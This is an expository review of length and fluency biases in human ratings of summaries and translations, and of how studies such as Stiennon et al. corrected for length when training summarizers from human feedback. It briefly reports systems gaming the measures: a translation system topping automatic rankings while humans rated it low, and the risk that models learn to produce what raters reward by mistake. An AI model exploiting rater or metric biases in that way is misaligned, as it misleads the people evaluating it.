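# Length and fluency biases in human evaluation of summarization and machine translation, and their lessons for chatbot evaluation

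## What raters of summaries and translations are asked to judge

To find out whether a new machine translation or summarization system improves on an old one, researchers ask raters (also called annotators, labelers or judges) to read and judge its output. Raters make systematic errors. They tend to score longer summaries higher and to overlook errors of meaning in translations that read well. Both biases now matter for chatbots too, because developers use similar human judgments to rank and train them.

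### Why word overlap did not replace the rater

Neither summarization nor translation has a single correct output. In *What is a Better Translation?*, Koehn (2011) shows a short Chinese sentence that ten human translators translated into English in ten different ways, and adds that the same people would produce more versions the next day. Automatic scores deal with this by measuring how close the output is to a reference, a human-written translation or summary of the same text.

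The best-known score for translation is BLEU. It works on n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, BLEU takes the share of the system's n-grams that also occur in a reference, which gives four precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$, and combines them:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

*BP* is a brevity penalty, which equals 1 if the system's output (length *c*) is longer than the references (length *r*), and $e^{1-r/c}$ otherwise. Without it, a system could score well by writing only the few words it was likely to get right. For summaries, Lin's software package *ROUGE* (2004) similarly counts the words and word sequences that a system's summary shares with human-written ones.

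Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, calls collective human judgment "the gold standard of evaluation itself" and presents BLEU as an inexpensive way to predict it. The prediction can be badly wrong. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, took an 18-token machine translation about a prisoner's flight to Miami and cut it between any two neighbouring words that did not appear together in a reference translation. BLEU ignores where in the sentence a match occurs, so the pieces can be arranged in at least 40,320 ways without lowering the score, and most of these arrangements are gibberish. BLEU also gives every word equal weight, so, as Koehn points out, a missing "not" lowers the score no more than a missing article.

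Human judges and automatic metrics have also ranked real systems differently. In a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, the Arabic–English entry that human judges placed first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced that entry by choosing among the machine's phrases and editing the result. Among the six fully automatic systems, BLEU scores matched the human adequacy scores fairly well. In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) reported on a workshop where entries from the company SYSTRAN took first place 32% of the time by human measures and 2% by automatic ones. The researchers treated the human judgments as authoritative and graded the metrics against them.

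Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people clearly preferred GPT-3's news summaries to those of earlier systems, even though GPT-3's scored about 7 points lower on a ROUGE measure. Researchers had until then treated a gap of about 5 points as a fairly reliable sign of which system people would prefer.

Newer metrics compare meanings as well as words, and many learn from past human ratings, but they have not replaced the older ones as the standard. One of them, COMET, receives both the source text and a reference translation. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) used it to score 6,902 good translations. Replacing the source with an unrelated one lowered the average score from 0.88 to 0.84, while replacing the reference with an unrelated one lowered it to 0.45. So COMET mostly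 measures agreement with the reference, as the older metrics did.

Systems that optimize for the metric are another problem. At WMT 2025, the annual machine translation conference and competition, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings in all but one language pair. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human raters placed it well below the top systems. When Koehn, Lakougna and colleagues (2025) released the automatic ranking, they warned that it might favour systems that generate several candidates and choose among them by automatic score. WMT (2026) still ranks automatic evaluators by how well their scores correlate with human ones.

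Human judgment is therefore still used partly because nothing better is available. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* calls it the gold standard but also lists problems with its quality and reliability.

### Scores, rankings and marked errors

The simplest approach is to ask raters for a numerical score. In translation, raters classically give two scores on five-point scales, one for adequacy and one for fluency. Adequacy is how much of the source text's meaning the translation conveys; Koehn describes it as whether part of the message has been lost, added or distorted. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text is in its own language, regardless of what it says. The two scores turned out to be more closely correlated than intended. For summaries, the closest equivalent of adequacy is coverage, how much of the source's important information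 the summary contains. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) had raters score coverage on a seven-point scale, along with accuracy, coherence and overall quality.

Raters use scales differently. In one campaign that Koehn describes, some raters hardly ever gave a 1, while another gave mostly 2s. In direct assessment, a later method, raters score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. Researchers then standardize each rater's scores so that those from harsh and generous raters are comparable.

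Alternatively, the evaluator can ask which text is better. Raters at the 2007 workshop saw up to five translations of a sentence and put them in order from best to worst, with ties allowed and next to no further guidance. With only two texts the task is a pairwise comparison. Raters found this easier: it took them 20 seconds a sentence, against 26 for the two scales, and they agreed with each other more. On kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranking reached 0.37, fluency scores 0.25 and adequacy scores 0.23. (None of these is high.)

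A comparison doesn't measure absolute quality, so the best of five bad translations still ranks first. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) add in *Contrastive ESA* that a system compared only with strong rivals ranks lower than it should unless a statistical model is used to correct the ranking. Comparison has nevertheless become the usual method outside translation. For example, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, is based on votes between two models.

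The remaining option is to have raters mark errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks each error in a translation and records its type and severity, and the evaluator computes the score from the marks. Error Span Annotation, which WMT used for most language pairs in 2025, drops the error types and has the rater add an overall score. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used a similar method for summarization, but recorded what was present instead of what was wrong. They split each reference summary into single facts and asked raters whether the system's summary contained each one.

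These tasks differ greatly in how much they leave to the rater's judgment. Checking a single fact requires only a yes or no answer. To rank whole translations, a rater must decide how many clumsy phrases are as bad as one wrong fact, and nobody else learns how they weighed the two.

### What the rater has in view

Gain and colleagues point out that raters need different evidence to judge fluency and adequacy. A rater can judge fluency largely from the output alone, but judging adequacy requires a second text to compare the output with.

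Evaluators have varied which texts they show raters. The NIST judges first scored fluency from the translation alone, then saw a reference and scored adequacy. They never consulted the Arabic or Chinese source. The 2007 workshop showed its raters the source and reference together. Koehn describes a test in which one person, who saw neither, corrected the machine's sentence into fluent English as best they could. A second person, who had both texts, then judged whether the corrected sentence kept the original meaning. It did in 52% of sentences for the best French–English system in 2009, compared with 85% for human translations put through the same procedure.

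A reference is convenient because the rater then needs only one language, but it is only one person's rendering. Gain and colleagues give the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which leaves open whose proposal it was. If the reference translator had to choose and picked Mohan, a translation that picks Ravi looks like a mistake, though the source allows it. Whether references sway raters is unsettled. Gain and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found they do and a 2017 study that found no significant effect.

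Summary ratings can change entirely depending on whether raters judge against the article or a reference summary. Liu and colleagues collected both kinds of rating and found almost no correlation between the two. Ratings against the article did correlate strongly with the preferences of raters who had not seen the article. Showing raters the article evidently does not guarantee that they base their judgments on it.

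### One question, five translations

A screen from the 2007 workshop shows how much a translation's adequacy can differ from its fluency. The German source is a question about whether the US can sustain its occupation of Iraq if it cannot provide the people with food, health care and other basic services. The outputs of five systems appear below it.

One translation begins "The US can maintain its occupation, if they cannot offer the Iraqi people food" and continues smoothly through the rest of the list. The English is passable, but the translation turns the original question into a statement and makes the failure to feed people sound like the condition for staying. The only trace of the original doubt is a stray question mark at the end.

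Another begins "Can the US their occupation sustained if it to the Iraqi people not food" and leaves its verb, in the German manner, for the end. No one would call this fluent. Yet it is still a question, it is about the same occupation, and the "not" still belongs with the food, so a patient reader can work out nearly all of what the source asks. (The other systems did damage of their own. One of them has the US maintaining "its employment".)

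The paper reports no scores for these sentences, but by the definitions, the smooth version should score higher on fluency and the garbled one on adequacy. A rater who has to rank them must decide which matters more. Without the source or the reference, a rater could still see that the garbled version is flawed but would have little reason to suspect the smooth one, which looks nearly fine. The smooth version is a mild case of a misleading translation, one that reads well but gives the wrong meaning.

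### Two biases, and what is only a preference

The claim that length can raise a summary's rating is separate from the claim that fluency can hide a translation's errors, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A longer summary usually contains more, so it may deserve some of its higher rating, and the rater can see all the content being credited. But when a fluent translation misleads a rater, the rater has failed to see an error.

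Length also creates a difficulty for whoever compares systems. A confound is a property that differs between the systems and could itself explain the difference in ratings. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, all three systems summarized BBC articles in a single sentence, but GPT-3's sentences averaged 27.7 words and the other two systems' about 20. If people prefer GPT-3, is that because it writes better summaries or because it writes longer ones? The raw preference cannot tell these apart. (Goyal and colleagues examined the effect of length separately for this reason.)

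A preference for longer summaries can be reasonable. Stiennon and colleagues call length "a confounding factor", but note in the same passage that the right length depends on how one trades conciseness against coverage. Someone who wants a summary to replace the article may reasonably choose a longer text than someone who wants a line for a phone screen. A rating is biased when it departs from what the evaluator wanted to measure, so if the evaluator wanted to know what people like, a rating that reflects their preference for length is not biased.

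Bias is hard to identify when raters haven't been told what counts as quality. Goyal and colleagues deliberately gave raters no definition of quality and asked which summaries they would like to see while browsing the web. A rater can hardly be wrong about that. Liu and colleagues wanted to measure whether a summary contains all *and only* the important information. Padding is a fault by that standard, so a rater who rewards it has made an error.

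Stiennon and colleagues wanted their raters to judge summaries as the researchers themselves would. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the project's researchers thought rather poor, which counts as bias by this standard. So Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters closely and kept checking their work. On a subset of comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, which suggests that the task leaves considerable room for honest disagreement.

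This defence is weaker for fluency. A rater asked about overall quality should give some weight to how well a translation reads, but one who picks a misleading translation because they missed the error has not expressed a preference about errors.

Developers now also use such judgments to train the systems. Stiennon and colleagues had raters pick the better of two summaries, and trained a reward model on those picks to predict which summary raters would prefer. They then trained the policy, the model that writes the summaries, to score well with the reward model. Developers later trained general-purpose language models on human preferences too, so a model can learn to produce whatever raters reward by mistake.

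## How length enters the judgment of a summary

A longer summary can hold more of the article, and raters reward it for that. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, measured this effect with a very simple summarizer that copies whole sentences from the top of the article until it reaches a limit of 50, 70, 90 or 110 words. Raters saw each summary next to a reference summary and were told to assume that the reference contained every key point. On a seven-point scale, the average informativeness rating rose with each increase in length, from 4.13 at 50 words to 5.22 at 110, although the summarizer was no better at choosing what to include.

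The same raters also judged verbosity by scoring how efficiently each summary conveyed the main point. This score went from 4.58 to 4.35, up to 4.42 and then down to 4.32. It fell less steadily than the other score rose, which suggests that the raters minded surplus words less than they valued extra content.

One likely explanation is that omissions are easier to notice than padding. A rater who knows that an article reports a prime minister's resignation will look for that in the summary and object if it is missing. Padding is usually true and on topic, so to spot it the rater has to judge whether the reader needs each sentence. The experiment is only weak evidence for this explanation, because news articles tend to put the important material first and the extra sentences may have been worth including.

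Raters also seldom get guidance on how much to penalize length. Even when Liu and colleagues asked for all and only the important content, each rater had to decide individually whether one more fact justified 20 extra words.

### Fixed limits and a price per word

The early summarization contests avoided most of the problem by making everyone write to the same length. From 2001, NIST ran the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), annual evaluations in which research groups summarized the same news articles. *Introduction to DUC-2002* (Over and Liggett, 2002) lists targets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 words for the first year, and of 10, 50, 100 and 200 words for abstracts in the second.

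Raters measured coverage against a human-written summary, which NIST had divided into units of roughly a clause each. For each unit, the rater marked the sentences in the system's summary that expressed at least some of the same facts, then estimated how much of the unit's meaning those sentences conveyed together, in steps of 20%. Raters complained that the scale had no 50% option. A summary's mean coverage was the average of these estimates over all units. Sixty-two percent of units scored zero.

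Adding text to a summary can raise this kind of coverage but shouldn't lower it. Raters did have to estimate how much of the leftover material was at least relevant to the subject. They rarely found any that was unrelated, because surplus text in a news summary is mostly just less important than the rest, and Over and Liggett concluded that the question wasn't very informative.

A common target deals with this as long as every system uses its full allowance. To reward systems that needed less, NIST also computed a length-adjusted coverage:

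$$\text{adjusted coverage} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\text{coverage} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{target length} - \text{actual length}}{\text{target length}}\right)$$

With a target of 100 words, leaving out one word adds 1/300 to the score, the same as raising coverage by half a percentage point. A word is therefore worth including only if it raises coverage by at least that much.

The formula rewards brevity heavily. Taken literally, it gives an empty summary a score of one third, the same as a full-length summary that covers half of the human one. Few systems came near half. In the official 2003 results, reported in *MEAD ReDUCs* (Radev, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2003), no automatic system had a mean coverage above 0.29 on 100-word summaries of news events. Over and Liggett thought that the adjustment worked, in that it rewarded shorter summaries, but added that the right size of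 the reward depends on the application.

Radev and colleagues describe the 2003 version of the score as rewarding summaries shorter than the target and penalizing all others. They used it as their main measure. Their system scored 0.137 at summarizing articles in response to a question, which ranked first of nine. The human-written summaries scored between 0.18 and 0.32.

By 2004 the organizers had moved to hard length limits of 75 bytes for a very short summary and 665 bytes for a short one (Over and Yen, 2004, *An Introduction to DUC-2004*). The ROUGE software cut off anything beyond these limits before it counted matches. The organizers also began asking raters how much useless, confusing or repetitive text they would remove if they were editing the summary to make it more concise, with five answers ranging from none to most of the text. This is a good question because raters have to look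 for padding to answer it.

Over, Dang and Harman (2007) recall in *DUC in context* that the organizers had at first considered length a key factor to investigate. Scores generally dropped as the target length got shorter, but the systems' relative standing changed little. Because length affected all the entries alike, the organizers could largely ignore it when comparing them.

### Sentences cut to the same degree

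Researchers working on sentence compression, the automatic shortening of single sentences, had no such contest and no common target. Napoles, Van Durme and Callison-Burch (2011) argued in *Evaluating sentence compression* that this made many of the field's published comparisons invalid. Their compression rate is the number of tokens (roughly, words) in the shortened sentence as a percentage of the number in the original, so a *higher* rate means a longer output.

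The researchers first had a leading system shorten 250 sentences to various lengths and asked raters to score the results for meaning and grammar on five-point scales. Both scores fell linearly as the sentences got shorter. This might have been a weakness of that system, so the researchers also shortened another 50 sentences by hand, to between under 10% and 100% of their original length. Ratings of these fell too, most sharply below about 40%. People can shorten a sentence only so far before they have to cut meaning.

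A difference of only 5 percentage points in the share of words kept could change ratings by as much as 0.1, and published comparisons often involved larger differences. In one, a system by Clarke and Lapata outscored an older one by McDonald, 3.76 to 3.50 for meaning and 3.53 to 3.17 for grammar, but it kept 78% of the original words while McDonald's kept 68%. When Napoles and colleagues reran the comparison with both systems at about 64%, McDonald's scored higher on both meaning (3.94 to 3.83) and grammar (3.87 to 3.66).

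The new difference was not statistically significant, so this doesn't show that McDonald's system was better. It does show that the original result cannot be taken as evidence for the other one. (The raters matter as well. McDonald's scores rose by 0.4 for meaning and 0.7 for grammar between the two studies, and Napoles and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different groups of judges.)

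Under one strict proposed rule, system A beats system B only if it does better at the same compression rate, or if its output is shorter and at least as good. The rule is safe but often can't rank the two systems, because the longer output often has the higher rating. Comparing them then requires rerunning one system at the other's length, which not every system allows.

### When systems began to choose their own length

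Summarization researchers then dropped their length limits. Sun and colleagues date the change to 2015, when neural networks began to replace older methods and designers let the networks determine the length of their summaries. Earlier studies had given reasons to vary the length, finding that people want summaries of different lengths for different kinds of information and that variable-length summaries were more useful in practical tasks.

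The automatic scores had to change too. Evaluators had been reporting ROUGE recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the summary, and without a limit a system could raise its recall just by writing more. From 2016 they switched to F1, which combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of the summary's words that occur in the reference:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Sun and colleagues ran the same summarizers at different lengths to test whether F1 penalizes long summaries, as it was meant to, since surplus words lower precision. F1 rose steeply with length up to about 100 words, then fell gently. The 16 systems they re-examined all averaged between 43 and 85 words, a range in which F1 did not penalize length. Even a program that picked sentences at random improved from 0.245 at 43 words to 0.296 at 85.

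Their remedy was to divide each system's F1 by the random program's F1 at the same average length, so a result of 1.35 means 35% better than chance. This changed some published conclusions. Many neural systems had failed to beat a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the article, but those three sentences came to 85 words, more than any other system wrote. One neural system with 62-word summaries had scored 0.392 to the baseline's 0.401, but after the correction it scored 1.40 to the baseline's 1.35. Adding a step that compressed sentences had seemed to make another system worse, but it raised that system's corrected score. The correction favors short summaries, however, because, as Sun and colleagues note, it is easier to beat chance by a wide margin when both summaries are short.

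Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in human ratings of six systems whose summaries averaged between 31 and 79 words. A system's average summary length correlated at 0.96 with its informativeness score. Raters also scored the longer summaries as *less* verbose and freer of unnecessary content, though with only six systems neither correlation was significant. Because length confounds such ratings, they wanted human scores corrected for it as well.

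### Four ways to rate the same summaries

Liu and colleagues went further and asked whether the pull of length depends on what the rater has to do. For a benchmark called RoSE, they had the same pool of crowd workers rate summaries of 100 news articles by 12 systems, all of them trained on reference summaries from the same news dataset. They used four procedures:

- In the "prior" procedure, raters saw only the summaries. They imagined each one as the summary of a longer news article and said how good they thought it was.
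- In the reference-free procedure, they had the article and judged how well the summary captured its key points.
- In the reference-based procedure, they had a reference summary instead and judged how similar the content was.
- In the fact-checking procedure, they had a list of facts from the reference and ticked those that the summary contained.

The first three used a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how each kind of score correlates with summary length, first across the averages of the 12 systems and then across the different summaries of a single article.

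| Procedure | Correlation with length, system averages | Correlation with length, single summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (summary only) | 0.833 | 0.431 |
| Reference-free (with article) | 0.875 | 0.545 |
| Reference-based (with reference) | −0.550 | −0.107 |
| Facts from the reference, corrected for length | −0.296 | −0.007 |

Raters in the prior procedure had no article, so they couldn't know what a summary left out, but they still preferred the systems that wrote more. Noticing omissions may therefore not fully explain why raters reward length. Perhaps a fuller text looks like a better summary.

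Across systems, the scores that raters gave with the article correlated at 0.926 with the scores they gave without it. Liu and colleagues also looked at four raters who had each judged about 20 articles under both procedures. A rater's scores with the article had a correlation of 0.404 with the same rater's scores without it, but only 0.188 with the average scores that other raters gave with the article. The sample is small, but in it a rater's preferences without the article predicted their scores with the article better than other raters' scores did.

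The reference-based procedure can still be biased even though its figures are negative. The reference summaries averaged 55 words and all 12 systems wrote more than that, so extra length mostly made a summary less like the reference. Raters who judged the references without knowing what they were rated them lowest. When raters could see the article, they gave the references 2.94, compared with 3.76 for GPT-3, whose summaries averaged 69.5 words.

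Length did not fully explain the scores there either. BART, an older system, also averaged 69.5 words but scored 3.52, lower than GPT-3.

### Counting facts, then charging for length

For the fact-checking procedure, Liu and colleagues wrote the lists of facts themselves, which took two to five minutes per summary and about 150 hours in all. They call each fact, with just enough context to be understood, an atomic content unit. Crowd workers did the checking, and their agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.22 to 0.35 for the other three procedures.

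One example concerns a football match in which the Arsenal goalkeeper, David Ospina, collided with Chelsea's Oscar. The reference yielded nine facts, among them that Ospina is a goalkeeper, that Oscar is Brazilian and that Oscar went off at half-time. A summary by a system called BRIO contained seven of them, while GPT-3's contained three. GPT-3's summary left out Ospina's name and the half-time substitution, and used the space to report that television pundits thought the collision deserved a penalty or even a red card. Raters who had the article preferred GPT-3's version, 4.00 to 3.33. It was the worse summary by the standard of the reference, but a football fan might well want to know what the pundits thought.

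The basic score is the share of the facts that a summary contains. If $A$ is the set of facts and $A_s$ the subset found in summary $s$, it is

$$f = \frac{|A_s|}{|A|}$$

Like coverage at DUC, this is pure recall, so Liu and colleagues added a penalty for summaries longer than the reference $r$:

$$\tilde{f} = f \cdot \exp\left(\min\left(0,\ \frac{1 - |s|/|r|}{\alpha}\right)\right)$$

Here $|s|$ and $|r|$ are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words. If the summary is no longer than the reference, the exponent is 0 and the score doesn't change. If it is longer, the score shrinks, and a smaller α makes it shrink faster. This is BLEU's brevity penalty reversed to penalize long outputs instead of short ones. With α = 2, the value for the main news dataset, a summary 1.5 times as long as its reference keeps 78% of its score, and one twice as long keeps 61%.

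The penalty moved the GSum system, which wrote the longest summaries (78 words), from second place to fourth, and GLOBAL, which wrote the shortest (55.5 words), from last to fifth. The two had almost identical ROUGE F1 scores, although GSum's summaries were 40% longer.

α has no independent justification, however. Liu and colleagues searched for the value that removed the correlation between score and length, and arrived at 2 for this dataset, 5 for one-sentence BBC summaries and 0.5 for summaries of dialogues. With 0.5, a summary half as long again as its reference keeps only 37% of its score. The near-zero correlation in the last row of the table is therefore there by construction and is no evidence that fact-checking resists length. And if some of the longer summaries really were better, the procedure removed that as well.

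Sun and colleagues had considered a penalty of this kind and decided against it because it assumes that the reference has the ideal length. That assumption is hard to defend in general, given how little raters liked the references, but it makes more sense if the task is to write a summary of about that length. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting length as a separate aspect of quality, so that readers can decide how much it should count.

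### A study that found almost no effect

Goyal and colleagues got a very different result. For each news article, their raters saw summaries by GPT-3, BRIO and a third system, T0, and picked the best and the worst, with ties allowed. The study used 100 articles from CNN and 100 from the BBC, with three raters for each article. A majority of the raters picked GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles.

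GPT-3's summaries were about 9 words longer on average, so Goyal and colleagues tested whether length explained their success. For each article, they correlated the difference in length between GPT-3's summary and the runner-up's (BRIO for CNN, T0 for the BBC) with the difference in the number of "best" votes. The correlation was 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC, so differences in length account for at most about 3% of the variation in votes. They concluded that other qualities must have influenced the choice. Their impression was that GPT-3's summaries held about as much information as the others and were easier to read, despite being a little wordier.

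Yet raters did mention length when they explained their choices in writing. They chose T0 as the worst system for 67% of the CNN articles, and their most common reasons included that its summaries were short, missed key points, and contained irrelevant details such as long quotations. Raters don't seem to have objected to T0's brevity on the BBC articles, where every system wrote a single sentence.

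### How both results could be right

These complaints are compatible with the low correlation because they concern different summaries. T0's CNN summaries were only about 40 words long, compared with nearly 60 for BRIO and nearly 70 for GPT-3. The CNN correlation compares only GPT-3 with BRIO, so it excludes the summaries that raters rejected as too short.

A correlation measures whether larger gaps in length went with larger gaps in votes, so it also cannot detect an advantage that is the same everywhere. If a longer summary wins the same few extra votes whether it is 5 words longer or 15, GPT-3 would benefit on nearly every article, but the correlation could still be close to zero.

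Part of the contrast with RoSE is statistical. The figure of 0.875 comes from averages over 100 articles, which cancel out most of the disagreement between individual raters. For single summaries, the same ratings give 0.545, which is a fairer comparison with 0.17. Length also can't explain much if it varies little. Goyal and colleagues asked GPT-3 for three sentences on CNN articles and one on BBC articles to match the other systems' style, and its summaries had the requested length 98% of the time.

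The instructions differed as well. People choosing what they would like to read while browsing the web may care more about ease of reading than people judging whether a summary captures the key points. The difference in instructions can't be the main reason, though, since RoSE's raters favoured length even when they had no article and only had to say how good a summary seemed.

A more likely explanation is that length affects raters' judgments most when the summaries differ little in other ways. RoSE's 12 systems had all learned from the same reference summaries and wrote in a similar style, so length was one of the few differences between them. GPT-3 wrote quite differently from its rivals, and on the BBC articles BRIO often got its facts wrong, which raters gave as their main reason for rejecting it.

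Neither study tested any of these explanations. Testing them would require raters to choose among several versions of the same summary, some lengthened by adding facts and others by using more words for the same facts. With only ordinary ratings, an evaluator can still try to estimate the effect of length statistically, as Stiennon and colleagues did with a regression.

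## Length controls in summarization from human feedback

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI planned to train a summarizer on raters' choices. If raters favoured longer summaries, the summarizer could succeed just by writing more. The team therefore restricted summary length before collecting ratings and corrected for the remaining differences in their analysis.

### From a Reddit post to a rater's choice

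The texts came from Reddit, a discussion site where users often add their own short summary to a long post, labeled "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). These summaries served as the references. About two thirds of the posts were about relationships, and none was longer than 512 tokens.

Stiennon and colleagues compared supervised models, which had learned to imitate the references, with feedback-trained models. The feedback-trained models started as supervised models and then learned, through a reward model, to write what raters preferred. The largest feedback-trained model had 6.7 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. A model's main score was the percentage of its summaries that raters preferred to the reference for the same post.

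The team hired raters through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, and paid them by the hour. During a paid training period, raters saw which summaries the researchers had picked and why. For each comparison, a rater first read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. The rater then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was.

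Most pairs had only one rater because the researchers wanted as many comparisons as possible. This made the data noisier. The majority choice of three raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater.

The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary in decreasing order of importance: essence (whether it represents the post well), clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Because conciseness ranked fifth, a rater who chose a fuller summary over a tighter one may have been following instructions. Correcting for length may therefore remove some preference for longer summaries that the researchers had asked for.

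### A window of 24 to 48 tokens

Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose reference summary was 24 to 48 tokens long. This and other filters cut the dataset from 287,790 posts to 123,169. They also defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens.

The window limits how much length can affect a rating, but less strictly than the common length targets of the early summarization contests. One summary can still be twice as long as another, and the feedback-trained models produced summaries towards the upper end of the range because raters preferred longer ones.

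The window also made the later correction possible. To estimate how two systems would compare at equal length, an analyst needs pairs of summaries, one from each system, that are about equally long. Few such pairs would have existed if most references had been 10 tokens long and most of the models' summaries 45.

As a side effect, the remaining references were better than average, so the models had to beat a somewhat harder standard than the typical Reddit summary. By the reward model's estimate, raters would have been about 1.6 times less likely to prefer the discarded references. However, the reward model tended to score longer summaries higher, so its scores for very short references are not entirely reliable.

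### Setting the length ratio to one

For the differences that the window let through, Stiennon and colleagues used a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it to their dataset of human comparisons. It predicts which summary the rater preferred from two things: which systems wrote the summaries, and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In symbols,

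$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(q_A - q_B + \beta \ln\frac{\text{len}_A}{\text{len}_B}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $q_A$ and $q_B$ stand for how much raters like each system apart from length, and β for how much they reward length. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. When the two summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the length term disappears. The length-controlled preference is therefore

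$$\sigma(q_A - q_B)$$

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose that $q_A - q_B = 0.62$, β = 0.87 and A's summaries are always 1.3 times as long as B's. The logarithm of 1.3 is 0.26, so the length term is 0.87 × 0.26 = 0.23.

- The raw preference for A is σ(0.62 + 0.23) = σ(0.85), or 70%.
- The length-controlled preference is σ(0.62), or 65%.

With the same β, a summary twice as long as the other would gain 0.87 × 0.69 = 0.60, almost as much as A's entire advantage in quality. The effect in percentage points also depends on the starting preference. A length term of 0.23 accounts for 5 points of a 70% preference but only about 1 point of a 95% one, so a small drop after the correction doesn't necessarily mean that length had little influence.

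The regression can separate β from $q$ only because the length ratio varies from post to post. If A wins more often on the posts where its summary is unusually long compared with B's, the estimate of β goes up. Pairs of summaries by the *same* system are especially informative, because $q_A$ and $q_B$ cancel and leave only the length term. The researchers had collected thousands of such pairs, including 11,346 from a single early supervised model.

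### How much of the advantage survived

Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback-trained model's summaries to the human-written references about 70% of the time. Correcting for length lowered this to about 65%, so length contributed to the result, but the model still clearly beat the references.

Length mattered more in the comparison with the supervised model of the same size, where it explained about a third of the gap between the two models' scores. Even so, a feedback-trained model with only 1.3 billion parameters had a raw score of 61%, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

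Stiennon and colleagues also plotted quality against length, and found that the feedback-trained model did better than the supervised one at every length. This check is useful because it compares summaries of similar length, so it doesn't depend on β or on how much raters value length.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later used openly released models to reproduce the improvement from feedback training and its growth with model size. But they used GPT-3.5 as the judge, so their results can't show how much of the original advantage came from human raters' preference for longer summaries.

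In another project on the same Reddit data, length accounted for more of the raters' preference. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) uses human raters to compare models trained on human feedback with models trained on AI feedback. Summaries from the model trained on human feedback averaged 161 characters, while those from the supervised model averaged 132. Raters preferred the former 73% of the time, but a similar regression estimated that this would drop to 61% if the lengths were equal. For the model trained on AI feedback, the figure fell from 71% to 59%. In both cases, the correction removed more than half of the advantage over an even split. When the task was to give helpful answers in a conversation, the same correction lowered the preference by only 2 or 3 points.

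### News articles and the first three sentences

Stiennon and colleagues also had their Reddit-trained models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The window no longer helped because the feedback-trained models' summaries had about half as many tokens as those of models trained on news, which left too little overlap in length for direct comparison. Raters instead scored each summary separately on a 1-to-7 scale, and the researchers used a linear regression to estimate how a system's score changed with length.

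They applied it to a surprising result. Raters scored the first-three-sentences baseline, known as lead-3, at 6.23 on average and the human-written references at 5.54. But lead-3's summaries averaged 475 characters and the references 314. Each extra 100 characters went with a rise of 0.34 points in lead-3's score, so at the length of the references it would be expected to score

$$6.23 - 0.34 \times \frac{475 - 314}{100} = 5.68$$

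That is still slightly above 5.54. The correction removed four fifths of lead-3's lead without reversing the order.

The researchers suspected an error, so they read a sample of the judgments themselves. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored lead-3 at least 3 points higher than the reference, and their written explanations made sense. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that wasn't in the article. The references were the highlights that news sites print with a story, often written for someone who has already read the headline. A rater who sees only the article and the highlights is right to mark the highlights down.

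### Guessing the winner from length alone

Stiennon and colleagues tested how well a rater's choice could be predicted by always picking the longer summary. They used pairs in which the same model had written both summaries, so that differences between systems wouldn't affect the result. For comparison, the table also shows how often a second rater agreed with the first.

| Model that wrote both summaries | Longer text matches the rater | Second rater matches the rater |
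|---|---|---|
| Reddit, supervised, 1.3 billion parameters | 54.4% | 68.6% |
| Reddit, supervised, 6.7 billion | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| Reddit, feedback-trained, 6.7 billion | 55.8% | 60.4% |
| News, supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 62.4% | 66.9% |

On Reddit, where the models were trained on summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, length predicted a rater's preference only slightly better than chance. On news, it predicted the preference almost as well as another rater's judgment did. The news summaries also varied much more in length, with a standard deviation of about 100 characters around an average of 300, so the longer of two summaries was often longer by a whole sentence.

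None of this shows that the raters were making a mistake. They were meant to judge as the researchers would, and on pairs from the smaller supervised model, the researchers chose the longer text 55.5% of the time and the raters 54.4%. The researchers' figure comes from a small sample, with a standard error of about 4 points, but it gives no sign that the raters cared more about length than the people who had trained them.

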